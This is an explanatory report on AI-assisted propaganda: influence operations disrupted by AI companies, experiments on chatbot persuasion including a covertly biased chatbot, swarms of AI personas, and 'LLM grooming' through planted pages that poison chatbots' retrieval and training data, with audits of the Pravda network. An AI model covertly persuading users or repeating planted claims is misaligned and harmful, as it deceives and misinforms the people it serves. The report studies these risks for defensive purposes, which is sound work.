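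### A research centre run from Russia

The other operation in OpenAI's October report was "Dark Clark". According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), its Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them create campaign content with its models. The exceptions included the fake leaked documents that Antoniuk (2026) mentions in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

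One scheme began in Peru in May 2026. The operators said they had posed as education officials in Lima and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) explains that the events were to feature Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose followers massacred Polish civilians during the Second World War. The operators said that some schools complied and sent photographs, and claimed to have then placed stories in Peruvian and Polish media accusing Ukraine of spreading extremism in Latin America. OpenAI confirmed that the articles had appeared, and one drew a response from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

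The operators also ran the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for research on relations between India and Latin America. They used the name "Mia Clark" to hire researchers in Latin America, pay their salaries and direct their work. OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the centre, many of them original research, and concluded that the employees didn't know they were working for Russians.

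The International Burke Institute, a cheaper front, left much more evidence that it was fake. It posed as an Israeli community of experts until OpenAI exposed it in August 2026, when the company banned Russian accounts that promoted it. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reports that 34 of 36 sampled articles under the experts' profiles were copied from elsewhere online. Some of the listed experts had never agreed to take part, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, and the institute's posts reached few people.

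OpenAI rated Dark Clark Category Five, and it is the first operation at that level that the company has reported disrupting. The politician's response probably explains the rating, since Category Five is for content that prominent people amplify. The operators' own reports would be a poor basis for the rating, because OpenAI found that some of them exaggerated successes or took credit for events that had happened without the operators. For example, the operators took credit for a false story about Argentina's president buying Cartier collars for his dogs. Earlier investigators had linked that story to Politology, a Russian influence network.

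The highest-rated case, the scheme in Peru, is weak evidence that AI-written propaganda is powerful. ChatGPT helped with translation, editing and forgery, but the scheme depended on deceiving schools and getting newspapers to print the results.

### Distribution as the bottleneck

GTG-54002 published roughly 90 times as many articles as Bogus Bylines, but found almost no genuine audience. If each of its 8,913 articles had ten real readers, they would have been read about 89,000 times in total, less than a single column in a newspaper with 100,000 readers. Doubling the number of articles would cost the agency little, but finding a newspaper willing to print one is still hard.

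The operations that spread furthest used someone else's audience. Many of the people who helped them, including the Florida publisher, the staff of PeaceVoice and the researchers in Latin America, were honest and didn't know whom they were helping. This made the deception harder to spot, because anyone who questioned these people would have found them sincere.

The method isn't new. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that a Chinese actor had placed long anti-American articles in mainstream Latin American news outlets.

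The Breakout ratings can't prove that distribution is the bottleneck, because the scale itself partly measures distribution. An operation can't reach Category Four without the media or Category Five without a prominent person, so the top-rated operations must have used real outlets and people. The weak response to GTG-54002's articles is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the scale.

Language models can help operations distribute articles as well as produce them at low cost. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI* reports the company's view that AI gave malicious operators greater scale, efficiency, fluency and editorial ability. An editor who would reject a clumsy column might accept the same argument in good English, cut to the right length. ChatGPT may have helped Bogus Bylines more by getting articles past editors than by increasing their number.

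DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, argues that generative AI can increase both the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it is still unclear whether these campaigns influence public opinion. An operation can reach many people without persuading them.

### Operations that companies don't see

Nearly all of this evidence comes from AI companies describing operations that they caught, and the selection could distort the pattern in several ways.

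Companies may catch an operation before it has time to find an audience. Anthropic often sees material while operators are still preparing it, and says it disrupted GTG-54002 early. Early disruption explains only part of the poor result, because the sites were publishing by September 2025 and Anthropic's report covers accounts it disrupted from December onwards. The network therefore had at least eleven weeks to attract readers.

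Successful operations may also be harder to find. An operator who runs an open model on private hardware leaves no record with an AI company, and well-run fake personas look like ordinary people. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, notes that the Dark Clark operators' reports to their bosses revealed information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. If the operators had written those reports without ChatGPT, the campaigns might have stayed unattributed.

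Each company also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an actor that used models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Lautman reports that investigators found invoices showing that Politology paid for both ChatGPT and Claude, though OpenAI couldn't establish whether Politology was behind Dark Clark. The Dark Clark operators may therefore have written their campaign material with another company's model and used ChatGPT only for the office work.

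These gaps make it risky to conclude that fake accounts and websites never find an audience. They matter less for the finding that mass production isn't enough to attract one, because GTG-54002 had the articles, sites and accounts and still attracted little attention.

### Swarms of personas

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, January 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that AI agents could overcome the distribution problem. They define a swarm as a set of AI-controlled personas that keep their identities and memories, coordinate towards a shared goal, adjust to people's reactions and need little human supervision.

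A new account has no audience because nobody has a reason to trust it. A persona in a swarm could join a group for new parents or football fans and spend months discussing those subjects, so other members would already know it by the time it mentioned an election. Thousands of such personas could also create a false impression of consensus, since people judge how common an opinion is partly by how many apparently independent people express it. If this worked, an operator could produce trust the same way it produces articles, by paying for more computing.

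GTG-84006's shared agent had long-term memory files listing approved sources, banned words and rules for avoiding detection, so it could keep producing content without a person directing each session. A Chinese studio behind fake dating apps also ran thousands of AI personas.

But the studio owned the apps, and their users had come looking for conversation. A political swarm has to work on platforms that try to remove it, among people who came for other reasons. It also needs accounts, which are harder to make than text. GTG-84005 had to keep renewing the internet addresses and login data of its thousand accounts, and Anthropic found no evidence that its content had spread to genuine communities.

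Another reply, made by Simon, Altay and Mercier in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), is that a larger supply of misinformation should have little effect, because people already have access to more than they consume and most pay little attention to it. This objection is strong for a swarm that only posts more, but weaker for personas that befriend people, because someone may listen to an acquaintance on a subject they would never have looked up.

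Coordination can also expose a swarm, as the near-identical articles exposed GTG-54002. Agents that vary their wording and timing would avoid that mistake, but they would still have to push the same message, which investigators could look for instead.

The Breakout Scale would be a poor way to detect a successful swarm, so the low ratings of today's persona networks don't settle the argument. GTG-84006 is in Category Two, and would be there even if all of the activist's contacts had believed the impostor. A swarm that changed many people's minds in private conversations might never rise above Category Three if no newspaper or politician repeated its claims.

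## Experiments on whether AI-written propaganda changes minds

The Breakout Scale measures how far propaganda spreads. To find out whether it changes minds, researchers mostly use survey experiments. They randomly choose some participants to read or discuss a persuasive message, then compare their opinions with those of participants who didn't. Because the choice is random, any large difference probably comes from the message. But researchers pay participants to focus on the message, so these experiments don't test whether a propagandist could get people's attention in the first place.

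### Written propaganda

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021. They took six short articles from covert campaigns, probably backed by Iran or Russia, and had GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, write three articles on each topic. Participants read articles on two of the topics and said whether they agreed with the main claims, for example that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall. They also judged claims from the other four topics without reading anything. Among people who hadn't read an article, 24.4% agreed with its claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the real propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version.

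A little human help closed the gap between GPT-3 and the original propaganda. Two of GPT-3's 18 articles didn't make the intended claim, and without them agreement was 45.6%, not clearly different from the rate for the original propaganda. With better-written instructions and only the best article on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%. That last figure overstates GPT-3's persuasiveness, because the researchers used the survey results to pick the best articles. A propagandist wouldn't have those results, and some of the chosen articles probably scored well by chance.

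Most participants had probably never thought about Saudi Arabia and the wall, so it isn't surprising that many agreed with the only thing they had read about it. The researchers told everyone afterwards that the articles came from propaganda sources, so the study can't show whether the belief would have lasted.

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DC Weekly, a supposedly American news site that belonged to a Russian operation. Its operators copied stories almost word for word from partisan and Russian state outlets until September 2023, then began using GPT-3 to rewrite stories with the slant they wanted. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level, though other unseen changes may have contributed. The researchers showed 880 American adults articles about Ukraine from before or after the switch. Both sets raised agreement with their main claims by similar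 amounts, and participants found the site equally credible in both cases.

DC Weekly's best-known success was a false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress. Wack and colleagues describe such stories as carefully crafted, and think the thousands of routine articles mainly made the site look like a real newspaper. If so, the operation depended little on how persuasive an average AI-written article was.

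### Conversations with a persuasive chatbot

A chatbot can also answer a reader's objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK and 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. On average, they ended 9.4 points closer to the model's side than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Goldstein and colleagues counted how many people agreed, not how far they moved along a scale, so the sizes of the two effects aren't comparable.

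In the British experiments, GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but the gain for GPT-4o was only about three points, which a smaller experiment could easily miss. The two studies agree more closely about personalisation, which had no clear benefit in Argyle and colleagues' study and added less than half a point in the British experiments.

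The amount of information mattered more. Models told to use facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. But telling models to use information also made their claims less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims was 62% with that instruction and 78% without it. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in their experiments. That works out to six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

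The errors seem to be a side effect of making so many claims. When the researchers told a model to invent facts, it made more inaccurate claims but wasn't more persuasive. A propagandist may therefore do just as well with many true but one-sided facts.

During election campaigns, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned 2,306 US citizens to a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, and ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). The chatbots had more effect on people who opposed their candidate than on people who already agreed. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, reports that likely Trump voters shifted nearly 4 points out of 100 after about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot, while likely Harris voters who talked to the pro-Trump one shifted only about 1.5 points. Both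 shifts are smaller than the British average, perhaps because opinions of Trump and Harris were already settled. In all three countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, whereas a covert operation would hide that intent.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human persuaders. AI moved British participants about 14 points on a 100-point scale, while ordinary members of the public moved them 4.7, professional canvassers 6.9 and elite debaters 8.3. The control group chatted with a model about something non-political. AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a model's replies to human length and speed, it did no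 better than debaters who had practised against it.

AI also did better than canvassers at raising money. Participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. But *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that a chatbot's effects on attitudes and on actions can be uncorrelated, so a message that changes opinions doesn't necessarily change behaviour.

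### How long the effects last

A month after the first British experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. According to a published summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin and colleagues, about a third of the effect in that study remained after more than a month. In the longest follow-up, from Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study, 2,782 participants rated the same issues again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

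Less is known about how long the effects of written propaganda last, because neither Goldstein and colleagues nor Wack and colleagues report a follow-up. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues found in *Dynamic Persuasion* (2025) that the effect of one short article or video from ordinary partisan media can last up to a week.

### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion during everyday chatbot use. They built a chatbot similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening, the chatbot secretly argued against one group's views on universal basic income (a regular government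 payment to everyone). The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, that would mean a shift of 1 percentage point from the covert persuasion and 21 from the open conversation. The true figure for the covert persuasion could be anywhere from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

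The result was weak partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. This happened even though there were many opportunities to raise the topic and, in the last few weeks of the experiment, new features encouraged people to discuss economics.

Low exposure explains only part of the difference, though. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who had a persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If those conversations had worked as well as the open one, the group's views would have shifted by about 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 standard deviations, five times the actual result. So low exposure accounts for roughly a factor of two in the tenfold gap, and weaker persuasion for the other factor of five. The sentences about basic income totaled 54 words in a typical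 covert conversation and 212 in the open one.

A company could have its chatbot argue at greater length, but users would be more likely to notice. Even with the more restrained approach in the experiment, people in the covert group were more likely than the control group to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

The experiment represents a company that secretly biases its own chatbot. An operation using fake accounts can argue more openly, but it has to find an audience first.

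### From one person to a population

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that mass impact depends on how many people a message reaches as well as how persuasive it is. A simple way to combine the two is

people changed = *N* × *r* × *e* × *d*

where *N* is the population, *r* is the share of it that the message reaches, *e* is the share of those people who engage with it, and *d* is the effect on people who engage. Here *d* is the rise in the share of them who hold the propagandist's view. The table uses invented numbers for an electorate of 10 million. The 20-point effect is close to the one that Velez and colleagues found for an open conversation.

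| Situation | Reached | Engage | Effect | People changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes part in a survey experiment | 100% | 100% | 20 points | 2,000,000 |
| A covert operation runs a very persuasive chatbot | 1% | 10% | 20 points | 2,000 |
| Half the country sees a weak message | 50% | 50% | 0.5 points | 12,500 |
| A popular chatbot persuades well but rarely discusses politics | 100% | 1% | 20 points | 20,000 |

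The covert operation's chatbot changes 2,000 people's minds. The weak message changes six times as many, although its effect per person is one-fortieth as large. If only 15% of the chatbot's effect remained months later, as in the longest follow-up, the number of people whose minds it changed would fall from 2,000 to 300.

Even these numbers may be too high, because the three factors aren't independent. People who choose to discuss politics with a chatbot probably care about it more than average, and Velez and colleagues point out that such people's attitudes tend to be the hardest to change. An effect measured on paid participants may therefore not apply to them.

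### Is the danger overstated?

Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument that people already have access to more misinformation than they consume concerns the middle of this formula. A language model can increase the supply without increasing *r* or *e*. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) similarly predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news, and that AI will reinforce their existing habits more than it changes them. Usage data support this. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the US midterms, about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude were about elections and voting, and only about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

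The effects of opposing campaigns may also partly cancel out, since Lin and colleagues' chatbots could move people towards either candidate, though not equally far. This would be less reassuring if only one side had good models or a large audience.

People who expect more harm can reply that propaganda is rarely a single message. Repeating a claim makes it seem truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* warns that generative AI could make repetition more effective by spreading one message across many sites and accounts. Goldstein and colleagues point out that reworded copies may look like the views of different people. Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025) report in *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* that repeated exposure to similarly biased online content can produce increasingly large shifts in voting preferences.

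Repetition adds more when each article's effect fades slowly. Suppose each article moves someone's opinion by *d*, and a share *k* of the accumulated effect survives until the next article. The total approaches *d* + *kd* + *k*²*d* + … = *d* / (1 − *k*). If each article moves opinion by 0.1 points, the total approaches 0.2 points when half the effect survives between articles, and 1 point when 90% does. This assumes that the fiftieth article works as well as the first, which probably overstates the total.

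The field experiment's weekly surveys showed no clear build-up of this kind. The third of participants whose earlier chats suggested the most openings for persuasion averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, but were no more persuaded than the third with the fewest openings, who averaged 0.78. However, an average of fewer than two conversations in eight weeks is a poor test of how seeing the same claim every day affects people.

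Propaganda can also do harm that the formula leaves out. The formula counts everyone equally, but the yacht story may have mattered mainly because members of Congress repeated it while the US was debating aid to Ukraine. Another possible harm is general distrust. People who learn that news sites and friendly strangers may be fake might stop believing the real ones, even if they never believed any propaganda. This is plausible, but the experiments described here were designed to measure persuasion rather than distrust.

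Fears that a single covert campaign could swing a large electorate look overstated on present evidence. The case for cumulative harm is weaker but largely untested. An experiment could test it by showing separate groups no articles, one a week or ten a week for several months, then measuring their opinions again some weeks after the articles stop. The gap between the one-article and ten-article groups should keep growing if effects accumulate, but soon level off if attention is limited and people start to skip articles.

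Baum and colleagues conclude that detecting whether the effects of partisan media accumulate would take an unrealistic number of participants. By a common rule of thumb, researchers need about 16*p*(1 − *p*) / *δ*² people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *δ* in the share who hold an opinion, where *p* is the share who hold it to begin with. If opinion is evenly split, detecting a difference of 1 percentage point takes 40,000 people per group. Detecting a change in 0.02% of the electorate, the effect of the covert operation in the table, would take 100 million people per group, ten times the whole electorate.

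A study that finds no effect on an election therefore can't rule out a small one. Researchers can learn more by measuring each part of the formula separately. Social networks and AI companies could help by releasing data on how many different people saw an operation's material and how long they spent on it, since view counts include fake accounts and people who scrolled past.

To test for distrust, researchers would need to measure belief in true news reports as well as in the propaganda's claims. Persuasion alone would raise belief in the claims without much changing belief in unrelated true reports. If distrust is the main harm, belief in the true reports should fall, including among people who rejected the propaganda.

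## Propaganda planted for chatbots to repeat

Propagandists who can't attract readers can publish material for chatbots to absorb and repeat, and so reach the chatbots' users. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, called this "LLM grooming" in February 2025. LLM grooming uses data poisoning to spread disinformation, and the user sees only a wrong answer, so it fits no single category of threat.

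### Two routes into an answer

Planted material can reach a chatbot's answers through training, since much of the training data comes from the public web. A model trained on passages that make a claim about a subject is more likely to repeat it. But the propagandist has to wait for the next model, often for months, and the claim competes with everything else in the training data on that subject. Developers also remove duplicates, so a network that republishes the same stories has to translate or reword them. Wikipedia is an indirect route, because developers use it as training data. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes how links to a group of pro-Kremlin websites got into the encyclopedia.

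Propaganda can reach a chatbot's answers faster through retrieval. A search engine ranks the pages that match the user's question and the chatbot draws on the top few, so a page can shape answers within hours of being published. Wei and colleagues treat adding false documents to a collection and getting those documents retrieved as separate attacks, and a propagandist needs both. Companies already sell ordinary brands help with getting their pages retrieved, under the name "generative engine optimisation".

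Propagandists benefit most from a chatbot's use of retrieval when there is a data void, meaning that few reliable pages exist on a subject. If a chatbot reads five pages to answer a question about Ukraine's national budget, a planted page has to outrank thousands of news reports to be one of them. But a planted page about the invented capture of a village may have no competition, because newspapers rarely report that a village has not been captured. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) gives the example of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village that Russia falsely claimed to have taken. In one of eight attempts, the model Mistral Large answered that Russia had taken the village, and cited Russia's defence ministry without any caveat. In another, it found no evidence for the claim.

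### Why two audits of the Pravda network disagree

The best-known suspected case of LLM grooming is the Pravda network, the group of websites that DFRLab found on Wikipedia. By early 2025 it had about 150 sites in dozens of languages, republishing Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, or about 10,000 a day, which is more than GTG-54002's seventy news sites published in total. Yet one of its English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month.

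*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), an audit for the company NewsGuard, concludes that the network targets AI models rather than human readers. The network's low readership is weak evidence for this, since GTG-54002's sites also had few readers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) points out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, and a huge article count could serve that purpose too.

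Sadeghi and Blachez tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the Pravda network. They asked about each claim neutrally, then as though it were true, and then as someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 34% repeated the claim, 48% debunked it and 18% did neither. Only 56 answers (12%) linked to Pravda articles containing false claims. The AI Incident Database (2025) reprints the full method.

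Alyukov and colleagues found much lower rates in a study published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. On 22 April 2025, they gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 in Manchester and Bern, using four instances of each chatbot in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

Sadeghi and Blachez counted an answer as misinformation even if it warned the reader to be cautious, while Alyukov and colleagues counted it only if the chatbot confirmed the claim. In the second study, 30 answers cited Pravda without using it to support a claim, and about a third of these presented its stories among conflicting reports. Counting all 30 as failures would raise the rate from 5% to 12%, still far below a third. The 12% leaves out any caveated answers that cited other sources.

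The prompts also differed. A third of NewsGuard's were written in the voice of the imagined propagandist, and some of those were designed to get around the chatbots' safeguards. Zelensky never banned Truth Social, but when NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, and their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), lists no Pravda citations for that prompt. A "why" question encourages the chatbot to search for reasons, and the pages that offer them are the ones where the false claim originated.

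But loaded wording can't be the only cause, because four of the ten chatbots NewsGuard tested repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Trump when asked a neutral question. Sadeghi also told DW that innocent prompts produced misinformation. NewsGuard's report doesn't give separate rates for the three kinds of prompt, so readers can't compare its results for neutral questions with those in the other study.

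The choice of chatbots probably explains less. If the four brands common to both studies had failed only 5% of the time in NewsGuard's audit, the other six would have had to fail 53% of the time to produce its average. Timing may matter more than it seems, because NewsGuard's report had been online for over six weeks by 22 April, and its debunkings may have filled some of the voids it tested.

The lower figure better reflects how often a popular chatbot endorsed one of these claims in spring 2025. The higher figure is closer to how often someone determined to hear a claim would have got it in some form. Neither shows how often ordinary users saw such claims, because both teams chose questions about known falsehoods.

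### Grooming or a gap in the news

The stronger result in Alyukov and colleagues' study is the pattern of citations. Each prompt produced 32 answers. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 20 of the 160 answers to prompts modelled on obscure Pravda stories, in 14 of the 160 answers to NewsGuard's prompts, and in none of the 96 answers about widely debunked claims. The researchers argue that successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of prompt, so they attribute the citations to data voids.

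A propagandist could groom chatbots by targeting data voids, as *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes. NewsGuard's co-CEO, Crovitz, also blames the voids in *'Data Voids' Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the Pravda network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject, whereas a network targeting voids would be more selective. This is a fair argument about the network's intentions, but those intentions matter less to the user, who gets the same answer either way.

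Citations also show only what a chatbot retrieved. A claim that a model absorbed in training comes with no link, so this study provides little evidence about propaganda planted in training data. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes a more suitable test, in which the Institute of the Estonian Language asked 60 models 75 questions about 14 propaganda narratives. The models couldn't search the web, according to *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026). Claude models did best, and Mistral's were in the bottom third. A Claude model graded the answers, which may have favoured Claude models, although disinformation experts checked its grading. A low score doesn't prove that anyone planted propaganda, since a model can learn the same narratives from ordinary Russian news or agree with a leading question.

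### Newer audits

*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports on a July 2026 audit by the British think tank Demos. Its researchers took 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organisation founded by the Wagner Group's late leader, and tested five models in English, French and German. About 17% of answers treated the claims as a legitimate part of the debate or endorsed them, and 52% rejected them in some way. Another 31% discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions. OpenAI replied that the researchers had used a retired model, available only to developers and not in ChatGPT. Mistral also said that the raw model in the test was different from its finished product.

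In October 2026, GDI published results for Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects it had already identified as data voids. Both models repeated a false or contested claim in about seven out of ten answers.

| Audit | Questions | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 false claims, each asked in three ways | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | 34% of 450 answers |
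| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts, from famous claims to obscure ones | Confirming the claim | 5% of 416 answers |
| Demos, July 2026 | 50 claims from one sanctioned organisation | Endorsing the claim or treating it as legitimate debate | 17% of answers |
| GDI, October 2026 | Subjects with little or no mainstream coverage | Repeating the claim, with or without a rebuttal | 70% (Claude) and 71% (Mistral) of 128 answers each |

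These figures don't form a trend, because each team asked different questions and counted different failures. GDI's 70% includes answers that repeated the claim but then contradicted it. Claude flagged or contradicted 60% of the claims it repeated, and Mistral 20%. Claude presented a claim as true in about 20% of all its answers, and Mistral in about 34%. Those rates are high for recent models and suggest that better models haven't closed the gap Alyukov and colleagues found.

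### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an account on X posted a video in which a man falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, of sexually assaulting him at school in 2012. The account used the name of a real former pupil, who told Lead Stories that the video was AI-generated and that Talarico had never abused him (*FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student*, 2026). Talarico had taught at the school, so checking that detail alone would not have exposed the fake.

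More than 850,000 people viewed the video in its first day, before X suspended the account, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Independent researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that has long made fake whistleblower videos. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) reports that such videos targeted a second Democratic Senate candidate.

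Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard asked AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Microsoft's Copilot passed on the falsehood, and so did two Google products, Gemini and AI Overview, the summary that appears above ordinary search results. AI Overview cited pages that didn't mention the matter. Neither company answered NewsGuard's request for comment. In September, both had announced safeguards for the midterms, and Microsoft had acknowledged that election information "changes quickly" and can lack essential context.

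A video did accuse him, so a plain "yes" would have been literally correct, but a useful answer also had to explain that the accusation came from an unverified account and that no established outlet had reported it. Lead Stories searched two news services for such reports on 21 October and found none.

The tools almost certainly picked up the claim through retrieval, because developers don't retrain and release a model overnight. The case also weakens Alyukov and colleagues' argument that users seldom meet planted claims because they would have to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered subject. A viral video can prompt thousands of people to ask the same specific question before any journalist has had time to check the claim.

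### What each label asks for

The Talarico case looks like data poisoning in its method, because false material got into the data that the tools retrieved. Its purpose was disinformation, and its symptom was a model error. Data poisoning is the least certain of these three labels, since it implies an attempt to change what a model says. The Council on Foreign Relations considers it unclear whether Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots or just benefited from them. Lawfare likewise distinguishes laundered stories that end up in AI answers from deliberate attempts to corrupt those answers.

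Fraudsters can also use the same method. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, reports an FBI allegation that an Oregon man manipulated AI Overviews to pass as an American football player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women. The purpose makes this social engineering, though Google's engineers would need to make much the same repair as for propaganda.

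A company that treats planted propaganda as poisoning will give the problem to its search and security engineers, who can demote or block bad sources. GDI tried this on Claude with a list of 191 sites. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it. Yet about as many answers agreed with the claim (10 and 13 of the 34), perhaps because other sites carried the same stories. The test was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Blocklists also go out of date. Decode39 puts the Pravda network at nearly 300 sites in 2026, about twice NewsGuard's count a year earlier. And the Talarico story began on X, which a search company is unlikely to block.

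Classifying a threat as disinformation leaves the response to platforms, investigators and journalists. X's suspension came after 850,000 people had already seen the Talarico video. A quick fact-check can help chatbots as well as readers because it gives search engines accurate material to return. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search companies work with news organisations to fill gaps in search results in advance, but no one could have rebutted the Talarico video before it was made.

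If the problem is a model error, the company that runs the chatbot has to act, whoever started the story. *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (Moody, 2026) describes a case in which the Regional Court of Munich took this view of AI Overviews. It issued a temporary injunction after an overview falsely linked two publishers to scams. The court treated the overview as Google's own content, partly because it made connections that appeared in none of the linked sources. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google is contesting the decision. No propagandist was involved, but under the same reasoning a company could hardly excuse a false answer by blaming whoever planted the claim.

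The company could make its chatbot refuse to answer when the evidence is thin. This would have worked for Talarico, but it could also block the first report of a real scandal or earthquake, which may have only one source. Answering with a warning withholds less information. When GDI asked Claude about Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim of its capture to Russian state media and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Under Alyukov and colleagues' rules, that answer wouldn't count as support for the claim, but under NewsGuard's 2025 rules it could count as misinformation. A developer who trained a model to do well on NewsGuard's audit would want it to debunk the claim outright, which the model can't honestly do until somebody has checked.

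Citations let users judge a source if the cited page supports the answer. The page AI Overview cited didn't. Users also have to recognise the source, which can be hard when one of the Pravda network's addresses is NATO.News-Pravda.com. Alyukov and colleagues found 30 answers containing a Pravda link that didn't support a false claim, and only one of those answers identified the site as a source of disinformation.

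## How taxonomies rank the threats

Any ranking of threats depends on what its makers count as important. They may rank threats by expert opinion, how often incidents happen, how much harm the worst incidents could do, or how much a defender can do about each threat.

The water company would rank its threats differently under each method. Its software engineers would probably put prompt injection first, because the brochure attack worked without any employee making a mistake. Its accounts department might see a fake invoice every week and put fraud first because it is so frequent. The directors might worry most about the false story of poisoned wells, since a panic over drinking water could affect a whole region. An auditor with a small budget would start with the rule about ringing suppliers before changing their bank details, which takes a few phone calls and would probably have saved £38,000.

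### OWASP's 2026 ranking

OWASP based the first editions of its ranking of risks to language model applications on practitioners' judgement alone. For the 2026 edition, it also gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. ReversingLabs reports that the project built classifiers to process the records and found 6,639 with enough detail to sort. The project left out the other 1,075, or about 14%.

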